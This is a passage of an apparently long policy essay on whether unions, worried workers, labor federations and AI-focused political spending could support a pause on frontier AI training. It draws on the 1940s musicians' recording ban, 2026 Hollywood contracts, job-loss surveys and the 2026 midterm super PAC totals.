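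The directors won an employer-funded training program to improve their AI skills. They evidently expect AI to remain part of their work.

### Why the contracts don't reach frontier training

The actors' clause on training covers only some uses of their work. If an unaffiliated company pays a studio for the right to train a publicly available commercial AI system on members' performances, the studio must notify the union. The union may then ask for a meeting about the license and any payment to performers, but it can't veto the deal. As written, the clause doesn't cover a studio that trains a private model for its own use, or an AI company that copies films without a license. The writers' clause is much the same.

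The unions couldn't have used these contracts to pause AI development, because their bargaining power is over the studios. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't sign the agreements and don't need new films to train better models. Amazon makes films under union contracts and also trains AI models, but the contracts cover only its productions.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes a way around this limit. Journalists, researchers and artists would pool the rights to their work and bargain with AI companies directly. The paper urges AI safety advocates to support the effort, arguing that it would keep a few companies from gaining too much power and would make AI safer. A large enough pool could in theory withhold its data and slow training. But Vincent, Prewitt and Li want fair terms and continued payment,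 and they expect the arrangement to produce more capable models. Members of such a pool would have the same reason to oppose a pause as a publisher that earns training fees.

### SAG-AFTRA and the ban on superintelligence

SAG-AFTRA has gone further in public than in its contracts. It endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which repeats the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a conditional ban on developing superintelligence. The union's general counsel and several of its board members also signed as individuals. PauseAI and ControlAI endorsed the declaration too, so the actors' union is nominally in the same coalition as people who protest outside AI companies' offices.

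Signing the declaration may not commit the union to much. The ban on superintelligence is one of 33 principles, many of them about subjects such as children, privacy and legal liability. The Future of Life Institute, which published the declaration, says signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles, and a signatory may care about only a few. The ban could also leave companies free to train models that are better than today's but fall short of superintelligence.

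SAG-AFTRA was friendlier to the industry in its response to the Trump administration's AI policy framework, published the same month. The framework would override state AI laws, yet the union "strongly supports" it, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’*. The union agreed that courts should settle disputes over training, and asked Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over digital copies of their voice and likeness. In 2024 it had also signed an agreement with Ethovox, a company building a foundational AI model for voice. These positions would be hard to explain if stopping frontier AI were a priority for the union, but they make sense if it mainly wants its members to control and profit from copies of themselves.

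Members of the British actors' union Equity voted overwhelmingly in a December 2025 indicative ballot to refuse digital scanning, according to Sky News' *SAG-AFTRA reaches tentative deal with studios, in bid to avoid strikes* (2026). A refusal could stop producers from making new replicas, but Equity is seeking clear terms and fair pay for scans.

### The recording ban of 1942 to 1944

On August 1, 1942, the American Federation of Musicians (AFM) barred its roughly 130,000 members from making commercial records. They could still play at concerts and on live radio, and the union later allowed special recordings for the armed forces.

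Records and sound films had been replacing live bands in theaters and on the radio since the 1920s. Musicians earned a fee for the recording session but nothing more when a station played the record. The 1909 Copyright Act gave rights over recordings to composers but not performers, and a 1940 court decision left stations free to broadcast any record they had bought. James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, claimed that records were destroying up to 60% of live music jobs. He complained that musicians, unlike other workers, were building the machine that replaced them. "The iceman didn't create the refrigerator," he said in a speech quoted by the union lawyer Mars in *The Silence Was Deafening* (2016). Writers now make much the same complaint about AI systems trained on their scripts.

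The AFM took about six months to put forward its terms. At a Senate hearing in January 1943, Senator Wheeler had to ask Petrillo, "What do you want and whom do you want it from?" (NAB Reports, 1943). In February the union proposed that record companies pay it a royalty on each record to help unemployed musicians. The companies refused because they didn't want to pay into a fund that the union alone would control.

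The record companies had prepared for the ban by recording as much as they could in the months before it. According to DownBeat (2022), this stockpile was useful for only about six months, because it could not include songs written after the ban began. The companies then reissued old records. Frank Sinatra's 1939 recording of "All or Nothing at All" had sold fewer than 8,000 copies when he was unknown, but it sold a million in 1943. Singers also recorded new songs with choirs instead of bands. Petrillo had approved the first such session, by Bing Crosby, but threatened further strikes once other singers copied the idea. The companies also tried recording in Cuba and Mexico, without success, according to a history by the Music Performance Trust Fund (2022).

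Decca settled first, in September 1943. It sold only records, while Victor and Columbia belonged to companies whose radio networks were still making money. Smaller companies soon followed. Decca then had the market for new popular records largely to itself, and Victor and Columbia gave in on November 11, 1944, after more than 27 months.

The royalty was small. By the figures that Stone (1944), in *Victorious Caesar Petrillo Talks; Hollywood Waits*, reported at the time, it came to 1% of a record's price, while the Trust Fund's history puts it at 2.5% of a company's gross sales. The fund collected about $4.5 million by 1947 and paid 45,000 musicians to give free concerts in places such as parks, schools and hospitals. That is an average of

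$4.5 million / 45,000 = $100 each.

Local 802 AFM's *Another take on James Petrillo* (2016) criticizes the bargain from inside the union. The recording ban cost striking musicians millions of dollars in wages, and the royalties went to Petrillo's fund instead of to the people who had played on the records. Congress outlawed the arrangement in 1947. The AFM stopped recording again for most of 1948, until the companies agreed to an independently run fund, which still pays for free concerts.

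### How long a union holds out

The AFM kept up its recording ban with the kind of stubbornness that supporters of a pause would want in an ally. Over 70% of the public wanted the ban to end, newspapers compared Petrillo to Hitler, and the Justice Department sued the union. The AFM ignored a back-to-work order from the National War Labor Board, and Petrillo turned down a personal request from President Roosevelt during World War II.

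But the union wanted money, and it let each company record again as soon as it agreed to pay. Victor began the afternoon after it signed, and Columbia started six hours later. The deal didn't limit the number of records or require theaters to rehire their orchestras. Americans bought 127 million records in 1941 and 400 million in 1947, so the technology Petrillo blamed for unemployment spread much further after his victory.

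Settling with one company at a time helped the AFM because Decca's sales pressured Victor and Columbia. SAG-AFTRA's separate deals with game companies worked the same way. A pause on AI training would weaken with every such deal, since the first developer allowed to resume would build the models the pause was meant to prevent.

A single case from the 1940s can't show that every union would settle. The musicians had lost work to a product that already existed, and a payment could replace some of their income. Payment is less useful to someone who fears that the next model will end their profession, and it does nothing to prevent extinction. Still, the AFM had more power over records than today's unions have over AI, because record companies needed its members to play, and it used that power to get a royalty.

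### Contract renewals and shrinking unions

Unions have an advantage over activist networks, which depend on alarming news to hold people's interest. A union contract expires on a fixed date, and the union then has to bargain over AI again even if the public has stopped thinking about it. SAG-AFTRA's rules for synthetic performers developed from a weaker 2023 clause. The union also bargains separately for commercials, under three-year contracts approved in 2025, so its negotiators will probably return to AI before the film contract ends in 2030. Between negotiations, union staff monitor whether employers comply.

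The longer contracts of 2026 weaken this advantage. SAG-AFTRA can't strike over AI under its film and television contract until 2030 (RedShark News, 2026). If a pause began in January 2027, the actors would have to wait more than three years before they could strike over AI under that contract. Even then, they would be bargaining over how studios use existing models, which they could do whether or not the pause continued.

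AI protections also compete with members' other needs in bargaining. The WGA's summary describes the health fund as a key focus of the 2026 talks and covers AI in one short paragraph. The union expects the contract to bring the fund at least $321 million in additional contributions. The directors named their health plan among their top three priorities, along with jobs and AI. Studios can offer money for health care in exchange for weaker AI terms, and a union whose members may lose their insurance would find that offer hard to refuse. Only 19.3% of eligible SAG-AFTRA members voted on the 2026 contract, which suggests that most weren't closely engaged with its terms, including those on AI.

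Falling employment makes the trade more likely. The WGA counted 1,819 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, 42% fewer than a year earlier. Cuts in television production explain much of that drop, and AI probably explains little of it so far. Whatever the cause, fewer jobs mean less dues income and fewer writers who could hurt a studio by striking. If AI does replace many writers and actors, their unions will have less power to oppose better models, even though they will have more reason to.

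A pause could slow that decline by keeping AI actors and scripts from improving, so these unions have a stronger reason to support a pause than a record company that earns training fees does. The unions are also likely to survive the decline. The AFM had 66,672 members in 2023, about half as many as during the recording ban, but it was still negotiating contracts.

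## Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI

Actors and writers could bargain over AI because they already had unions, but most people who fear losing their jobs to AI don't have one. Only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union. In finance and in professional and technical services, where AI can already do much of the work, fewer than one in fifty does. Workers who fear for their jobs are the largest group whose livelihoods depend on how AI develops, and according to Olson's theory they are also the least likely to organize.

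### How many workers are afraid

The measured share of workers who fear losing their jobs to AI depends heavily on the question asked. The first row of the table comes from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, which reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. The second comes from a survey by the polling company Gallup, reported in Saad (2026), *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*. The last two come from another Gallup study, described in Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*.

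| Belief | Share who hold it |
|---|---|
| AI will mean fewer US jobs over the next 20 years | 71% of adults |
| Technology could make my own job obsolete (a worry) | 27% of workers |
| Technology is somewhat or very likely to eliminate my job within five years | 19% of workers |
| Technology is very likely to eliminate my job within five years | 3–4% of workers |

The first figure has risen seven percentage points in two years, and the second has risen by the same amount in one. The gap between 71% and 19% suggests that most people expect AI to take other people's jobs rather than their own. Still, 19% of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States is about 30 million people, nearly 200 times the membership of SAG-AFTRA. The 3–4% who are most worried number about 5 or 6 million.

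### What has happened to jobs so far

No official statistic counts the jobs lost to AI. American employers shed 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). But that is the net change from all causes, and with unemployment down to 4% that month, the labor market showed no sign of mass displacement.

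The clearest measured effect is on young people. Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that after generative AI spread, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline. If the decline comes from employers hiring fewer beginners, the people affected may never learn that AI was the reason, and they have no workplace in which to organize.

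Employers' announcements give a larger and less reliable figure. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks planned job cuts and the reasons employers give for them. Blumenfeld (2026), in the firm's *Challenger Report*, counts 692,510 planned cuts from January through November 2026, down 41% from a year earlier. Employers attributed 142,393 of them to AI, up 160%, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The cuts attributed to AI equal about one American job in 1,100. Cuts for all other reasons roughly halved, so employers may partly be blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, since adopting AI sounds better to investors than falling sales.

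The number of job cuts that employers blame on AI varies widely from month to month. It was 20,992 in November, more than 16 times October's total. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes the firm's Andy Challenger, who noticed that consumer products makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030. Such a plan makes the news years before most of the workers leave, and the company may change it.

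Forecasts are much higher still. Gonzalez (2026) reports that around 11 million US workers may face displacement by AI, about 77 times the number of job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that AI could push unemployment as high as 20%.

The 30 million worried workers expect to lose their jobs to AI within five years. If AI cuts continued at their 2026 rate, they would total about 780,000 in that time, or one for every forty of these workers. If cuts instead kept growing by 160% a year, the total would be close to 30 million. Neither extrapolation is a forecast, but the gap between them shows how little workers can know about their own risk, which makes it hard to judge whether their fear is reasonable.

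### Why fear seldom leads to organizing

Suppose a worker who earns $60,000 a year thinks there is a 10% chance of losing a year's pay to AI, and believes that a pause would halve that chance. The pause is worth $3,000 to this worker, ten times the $300 stake in the first illustration of Olson's theory. Together, thirty million such workers would have $90 billion at stake. Yet a worker who gave $50 to the campaign in that illustration could expect to get back only three-hundredths of a cent.

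A worker can also spend the $50 on a course in using AI. The worker gets all of the benefit, so the course is worthwhile if it raises their expected earnings by $50. People threatened by a data center have no comparable way to protect themselves except moving.

The Gallup study suggests that workers who fear for their jobs do look for individual solutions. Makridis compares the same people at different times and finds that when they thought their jobs were at risk, they were 4.1 percentage points more likely to be actively looking for another one. They were also less engaged in their work and more burned out. The study doesn't measure political activity, but someone who is exhausted and applying for jobs is unlikely to join a long campaign.

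Workers who strongly agreed that their employer respected them, or cared about their wellbeing, were six to seven percentage points less likely to worry about displacement. This held even though workers in jobs more exposed to AI were more fearful overall. Good managers may have been truthfully telling their staff that their jobs were safe. But if good treatment alone reduces the worry, companies can shrink this constituency cheaply without giving up any AI.

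Organizing is harder still because AI may threaten workers' jobs at different times, affecting translators in one year, insurance clerks in another and accountants later. Those who lose their jobs leave the workplace where they might have organized, and many find other work.

### Whether expecting harm changes what people want

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 adults in seven countries (at least 2,000 in each) to choose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The researchers randomly varied each proposal's goal (protecting people from AI harms or strengthening innovation), author (governments or technology firms) and level (national or international) to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare.

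A safety goal made a proposal 12.5 percentage points more likely to win than an innovation goal. People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. The difference was 12.1 points for the workplace alone, and it varied a good deal by country.

| Country | Advantage of a safety goal (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 |
| Germany | 21.0 |
| United States | 16.8 |
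| South Africa | 14.2 |
| Brazil | 9.3 |
| India | 3.0 |
| China | 1.3 |

The differences in India and China are too small to distinguish confidently from chance.

Before comparing the workplace proposals, respondents said whether AI at work would affect them personally and whether the effect would be good or bad. Those who expected harm preferred safety more strongly than those who expected to benefit, as the researchers had predicted before collecting the data. The same was true for policing and warfare. The paper shows this difference in a chart but doesn't give a figure for it. People with high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job had a preference for safety 8.5 points weaker than people with none of these, which counts against the hope that threatened professionals will lead a movement against AI.

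The experiment randomized the proposals but couldn't randomize who expected harm. A generally anxious person may both expect to lose a job and like the word "safety". The result therefore supports a link between feeling at risk and wanting protection, but it doesn't prove that a layoff notice would change anyone's politics.

Occupation made no significant difference to whether people thought AI needed regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg take this to mean that worries about displacement are broadly shared instead of concentrated in particular groups. The occupational categories were coarse, with all professionals and managers grouped together, and finer ones might have shown a difference for translators or programmers. But the finding is what one would expect if the interest were diffuse.

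Respondents who chose "safety against AI harms" could have meant advance notice of layoffs as easily as a halt to training. In the workplace comparisons, people had no clear preference between rules written by governments and by technology firms. Only a government can impose a binding pause, so a public that would accept the companies' own rules at work is not close to demanding one.

### Dockworkers and truck drivers

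A few workers can stop something that the rest of the economy needs. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents about 45,000 dockworkers at ports from Maine to Texas, went on strike for three days in October 2024 over pay and automation. If the strike cost the economy $1 billion a day, which is lower than many estimates, that was about $22,000 a day per striker. An office worker who stays home costs an employer perhaps a few hundred dollars a day.

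The strike ended with an agreement to raise wages by about 62% over six years. The two sides reached a deal on automation in January 2025, after President-elect Trump publicly took the dockworkers' side. Members approved the contract the next month with almost 99% of the vote. The contract keeps an existing ban on fully automated equipment, which works without any human involvement. Ports may add semi-automated cranes, but according to press reports they must hire at least one dockworker for each new crane. These terms last until September 2030.

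The dockworkers won a real restriction on technology, and it will last about as long as many proposed AI pauses. But it covers only the use of machines at their own ports. Companies can still develop better automated cranes and sell them to ports in other countries. In November 2025 the ILA met foreign dockworkers' unions in Lisbon to plan joint resistance to automated terminals, which shows that it understands the problem. Even a worldwide agreement among dockworkers, however, would not restrict language models.

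The Teamsters, a union of about 1.3 million members that includes many truck drivers, backed a 2023 California bill that would have required a trained human on board any self-driving truck heavier than 10,000 pounds. Legislators of both parties passed it by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying existing law already let the state regulate the trucks. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024. In April 2025 California's motor vehicle department published draft rules that would allow companies to test heavy driverless trucks, and the next month the company Aurora began commercial driverless runs in Texas.

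The Teamsters have more members than the ILA, the dockworkers' union, but less control over the technology they oppose. A freight company can send goods with a non-union driver, and Aurora doesn't employ Teamsters who could strike against it. The dockworkers got a contract, while the Teamsters' bills met two vetoes. Still, the bills showed that legislators will vote to protect a recognizable group of workers from a particular machine.

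Most workers who fear AI are in a weaker position than either. If copywriters strike over AI software, for example, a company can use that software to replace them.

### What the labor federations ask for

The AFL-CIO, the main American labor federation, has more than 60 member unions representing about 15 million workers. In its "Workers First" agenda, launched in October 2025, it asks for stronger bargaining rights, training, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, and a role for workers in designing the technology. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a policy brief the Economic Policy Institute produced with the federation's technology institute, argues that workers need "countervailing power as employers deploy AI". An earlier brief in the series covered unemployment insurance. These proposals are meant to get workers a better deal, on the assumption that AI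 will keep spreading.

Britain's Trades Union Congress takes a similar position. Its 2024 draft AI bill would make employers consult staff before using AI for important decisions such as hiring and firing, and would give workers a right to have a human review those decisions.

The AFL-CIO is cautious partly because some of its members benefit greatly from AI. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, reports that data centers accounted for all the growth in nonresidential construction spending in July 2026. An electricians' local in Northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of new apprentices to build them. North America's Building Trades Unions, an alliance of 14 construction unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March. Unions like these have led the fight in state capitals and in Washington against moratoriums on data centers.

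An electrician on a data center site knows which job a halt to construction would end, while a clerk only suspects that a model not yet trained might replace her. So in a federation that has to satisfy both, the electricians' union will usually care more about the vote. The president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, which represents people like the clerk, argued in September that labor should unite against data centers because of the technology they make possible, but the federation's leaders have not taken up the idea.

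Arria (2026), in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, describes rank-and-file union members resisting leaders who embrace AI.

The big exception is the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), which has about 1.8 million members. On December 1, 2026, its president, Randi Weingarten, called for an "immediate pause" on building or releasing any frontier AI that could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's survival. In *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, Weingarten (2026) wants the pause to last until enforceable and independently verified safeguards are in place, and would also ban AI systems that improve themselves. She had been moving in this direction for months. VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’* quotes her as saying that warnings about rogue AI agents "are no longer the stuff of science fiction".

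Weingarten's call for a pause is far closer to what PauseAI wants than anything in a Hollywood contract, and she leads a union with staff and money. SAG-AFTRA endorsed a ban on superintelligence as one item in a long declaration, whereas the pause is her main point. She mentions workers' economic security but argues mostly from the danger of losing control of AI. Teachers are also not obviously among the first people AI will replace. So the clearest union support for a pause seems to come more from a leader's judgment about catastrophe than from members' fear for their jobs.

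It is too early to say how much the union will do about it. The AFT runs an academy that trains teachers to use AI, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Mills Rodrigo, Weingarten said in the summer that the union did not support a national moratorium on building data centers. The positions are compatible, since schools can use today's models while companies refrain from training more dangerous ones. Still, taking money from the companies it wants to stop may make the union reluctant to oppose them, both because relations are friendly and because the companies could end the funding.

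The largest American union, the National Education Association, has about three million members and is not part of the AFL-CIO. Its 2024 policy statement on AI is about schools. The union wants teachers to remain at the center of education and to have a say in which AI tools schools adopt.

### Money for displaced workers

Governments could also compensate workers for their losses. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes several American proposals. Senator Mark Kelly would have technology firms pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental repairs. Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund. A tax bill has a practical advantage over a pause, because the Senate can pass major tax measures with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

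A tax would suit many frightened workers better than a pause if they mainly want an income, but it could also turn them against a pause later. If the public fund held shares in AI companies, or depended on taxes from their profits, a halt to training would reduce what it could pay. Workers would then have a financial stake in continued training, like a publisher with a training license or a donor with Anthropic shares. Senator Sanders has also introduced a bill for a moratorium on new data centers, which could lower the value of his proposed fund.

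### Fear during a pause

A pause on training would leave employers free to use the models they already have, and most have barely started. A Gallup survey of 23,717 employees found that half used AI at work at least a few times a year but only 13% used it daily, according to WICPA's *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (2026). Large companies take years to rebuild their work around new software. If a pause began in January 2027, Procter & Gamble could still spend the next three years carrying out its job cuts with existing technology.

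So workers would probably stay afraid during a pause, which is an advantage over activist networks whose recruits lose interest when the frightening news stops. But continued layoffs might also convince people that the pause hadn't helped them, because they would see accountants losing jobs to existing models and couldn't identify those who kept their jobs because a better model was never trained. The pause would also cause layoffs among people building data centers, and those workers would know to blame it.

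Frightened workers in those years are likely to demand limits on deployment, such as notice, severance pay or a rule against replacing staff. Weingarten's version of a pause includes deployment, but only of systems that pose catastrophic risks, so it would hardly cover the software that answers an insurance company's phones.

### Whether using AI wins workers over

Supporters of AI predict, more hopefully, that people will get used to it, find that it takes over the dull parts of their work and makes them more productive, and resist attempts to hold it back. On this view, fear is a passing reaction to something unfamiliar, and the 30 million will shrink as AI spreads.

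So far, fear of job loss has risen with AI use. Makridis found that workers who used AI several times a week or more were over twice as likely to fear losing their jobs as those who used it a few times a month or year. Workers who see AI do half their work may start to worry that it could do the rest. Part of the gap could arise because frequent users tend to hold the jobs that AI can do most easily, but familiarity with AI evidently hasn't calmed them.

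That doesn't settle how they would vote on a pause. A programmer can dread the next model and still be unable to imagine working without the current one. A training pause would let her keep the current one, so she could support it more easily than a ban on AI at work. But she might fear falling behind foreign competitors with better tools, and an employer could easily encourage that worry. Sanders (2026), reporting for the Associated Press on Gallup's polling, found that people who avoid AI have other reasons. Many simply prefer to work without it, while others have ethical objections or worry about privacy. Some of them would probably drop their objections if their jobs came to depend on AI.

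Retraining could change minds more than using AI does, but few employers have tried it seriously. Reese (2026), in *Worker Anxiety Over AI Is Growing*, reports a national survey that found anxiety rising while employers failed to prepare their staff with training or guidance. The data center apprentices are the best example of how retraining could work. A laid-off office worker who became an electrician would have a good wage, a union and a strong reason to want construction to continue, because a pause that reduced demand for data centers would threaten their second career.

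## How the groups fared in the 2025 Senate vote and the 2026 elections

Groups that want different things from AI companies can still work together against a proposal that threatens all of them. In 2025, Congress considered a ban on state AI laws, and a coalition that included unions, musicians and AI safety groups helped defeat it. In the 2026 congressional elections, donors who wanted stricter AI rules outspent those who wanted looser ones. Both contests tested whether the AI industry's opponents can win in national politics, though neither was about a pause.

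### The ban on state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI regulations into a huge tax and spending bill, which passed the House by one vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene later said she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the ban. Federal laws that override state laws, a practice called preemption, usually set federal rules on the same subject, but this bill set none. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly lobbied for the ban. Its supporters argued that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies down and help China.

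The bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, but each provision had to affect the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore turned the ban into a condition for funding. A state could get a share of a new $500 million fund only if it stopped enforcing its AI laws.

The ban's opponents each had something to protect.

| Opponent | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| 40 state attorneys general from both parties | To keep enforcing consumer protection laws against AI companies |
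| 17 Republican governors | To keep the states' power to make their own laws |
| Child safety groups | State laws protecting children online |
| Musicians and actors | State laws against unauthorized AI copies of voices and faces |
| The AFL-CIO and other unions | State limits on how employers use AI |
| AI safety groups such as Encode | State safety laws like the ones California and New York later passed |
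| Anthropic | National transparency rules instead of a ban with nothing in its place |

Even if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to remove the ban, they would need four Republicans. Josh Hawley of Missouri, a longtime critic of big technology companies, had promised to fight it. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin thought it was too soon to stop states from acting. Susan Collins of Maine and the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey sponsored an amendment to strike the ban.

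The fourth was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 she agreed with Cruz on a shorter, five-year ban that would exempt laws on children's safety and on people's voices and likenesses. Critics pointed out that a state law would lose its exemption if it put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and joined Cantwell's amendment. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

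The margin exaggerates the opposition to the ban. The four Republicans who had objected were enough to defeat it, so the other senators gave up little by joining them. Even Cruz voted to remove the ban, presumably because he could see that he had lost. Republican leaders also wanted to finish the bill, which passed the Senate later that day only because Vice President Vance broke a 50–50 tie.

Blackburn's short-lived deal shows how the coalition might have split. It offered concessions to musicians and parents, while AI safety groups would have lost the state laws they cared about. SAG-AFTRA opposed the ban in 2025 but backed the Trump administration's preemptive framework the next year.

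Congress rejected preemption again that winter, when supporters tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. It was the second failure within five months, according to Quartz. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Passing a pause would be much harder than stopping the ban. A majority of senators could remove the ban from a bill, but a pause would normally need 60 votes and then the president's signature. A pause would also lose the support of some of the 2025 coalition. Governors who were defending their states' powers have no obvious reason to want a federal halt to AI training, and Anthropic would be one of the first companies it stopped.

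### The networks that spent money in 2026

Most of the AI money in the 2026 midterms went through two networks of super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two newer groups joined late in the campaign. The table draws on *The AI factions* (Gage 2026), a guide to AI politics that groups the networks by what their backers believe.

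| Network | Main donors | Goal | General election record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25M each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna ($25M) | Light federal rules that override state laws | Lost the three races it entered that Gage calls competitive |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40M to its nonprofit arm); AI researchers | Binding safety rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
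| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees; the teachers' union AFT; a professors' association | Stronger regulation, and making AI industry money a liability for candidates | All five of its targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors | Making Democrats the party that stands up to the AI industry | All six of its targets lost |

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and copied a strategy from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024, the crypto super PAC Fairshake had spent tens of millions of dollars to punish candidates who favored strict rules. If politicians fear such spending enough, a super PAC can influence even those it never spends against. Public First formed a few months after Leading the Future so that politicians who supported AI regulation would have a well-funded ally too.

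Some donors joined Public First's side because of the threat from industry money. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a crypto investment fund, told Curi that he started giving after he saw what Leading the Future was doing (*AI safety money floods into political races*, 2026). Other donors told her they were motivated more by fear that industry money would silence candidates than by any particular policy. Such support could shrink if the industry stopped threatening people. During a long pause, AI companies might do better to lobby quietly than to give these donors something new to oppose.

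### Why the spending totals differ

Gage reports that AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million on federal elections. Of that, $44.4 million came from groups that favor stricter AI rules and $27.9 million from groups that favor looser ones. These are independent expenditures, meaning money spent for or against a candidate without the candidate's cooperation. Other published totals range from $48 million to $250 million, mostly because they count different things.

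| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $250M | Spending by crypto and AI super PACs together |
| $170M | The crypto part of that spending |
| $79M | AI super PAC spending on 68 House and Senate seats |
| $72.3M | AI super PAC spending recorded by November 6 |
| $48M | Spending by AI safety groups and individual donors by mid-October |
| Over $180M | Contributions from AI companies, executives and investors by late September |

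The first two figures come from White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. Subtracting one from the other leaves about $80 million of AI money, close to the $79 million that Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, takes from White's tracker. Gage's total probably differs from the $79 million because the two counts include different groups. Some groups are hard to classify, such as You Can Push Back, a super PAC that works mainly for AI regulation but is funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. The $48 million in Curi's article is more than Gage's $44.4 million because it includes researchers' personal donations.

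Even the total for a single race can differ between sources. In South Carolina's Senate race, federal filings showed $3.2 million from Leading the Future's network for the Republican, Darline Graham, while press reports put the figure at $4.8 million.

The contributions total comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). It includes gifts to nonprofits as well as super PACs, on both sides of the argument over regulation. It is also higher than the spending total because groups don't spend everything they receive. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists two committees funded by Meta, with $65 million between them, as dormant.

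Leading the Future had raised more than $75 million by June, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. It had just over $20 million left in November, after spending about $28 million on congressional races. Roughly $25 million or more must have gone to other things, such as staff, polling and state politics. WYSU (2026) reports that it also funded a PAC supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

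Adding up the committees' receipts would count some of this money twice, because Leading the Future moved $10 million to each of two affiliates, one for Democrats and one for Republicans, in the second quarter of 2026 (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)). In April, the network claimed that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million. That figure may include pledges as well as payments, and one of the largest pledges later fell through.

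### Elections and lobbying

Technology and AI companies, including Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and OpenAI, spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, according to figures from the watchdog group Issue One that Quartz reports. At that rate, they would spend

$50 million × 24/9 = $133 million

over a two-year election cycle, nearly five times what the pro-industry super PACs spent on candidates. The comparison is rough, because these companies also lobby about taxes, antitrust and many other subjects. But it means that the industry's opponents outspent it only in the smaller of the two contests. Lobbyists also keep working after an election, when legislators write the details of bills and the public has largely stopped watching.

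Still, that lobbying didn't save the ban on state laws. Money seems to have helped the companies less once the subject attracted public attention.

### How much of the pro-safety money is industry money

In the 2026 elections, the groups favoring stricter AI rules spent about $1.60 for every dollar spent by the other side. Olson's theory suggests that AI companies would instead outspend the people who want to restrict them. But the largest known donor to the groups favoring stricter rules is itself an AI company.

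Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit arm $20 million in February 2026 and had given another $20 million by November. In June, before the second gift, the nonprofit said it had raised $80 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Even if nobody else gave after June, the total would be $100 million, so Anthropic's share is at most 40%.

Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the company's gifts on elections, so the $44.4 million in pro-safety election spending does not include $40 million from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network, and some of the company's researchers also donated. The company's gifts probably still help the super PACs indirectly, because if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's staff, lobbying and issue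 advertising, the nonprofit can send more of its other donors' money to its super PACs.

Anthropic is therefore a patron in Walker's sense, but it probably wouldn't fund a campaign for a pause. It said publicly that it opposed federal efforts to block state laws without adequate safeguards, and the rules Public First wants would let Anthropic keep training models. If Public First campaigned for a pause, it would be asking Anthropic, its biggest known donor, to fund an effort to stop Anthropic's own business.

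Guardrails Alliance depends less on AI companies, though some of its donors work for them. It had raised $11.7 million by October, much less than Public First, but a union, the AFT, backs it and could keep contributing from its members' dues even if AI shares crashed.

### The Bores primary

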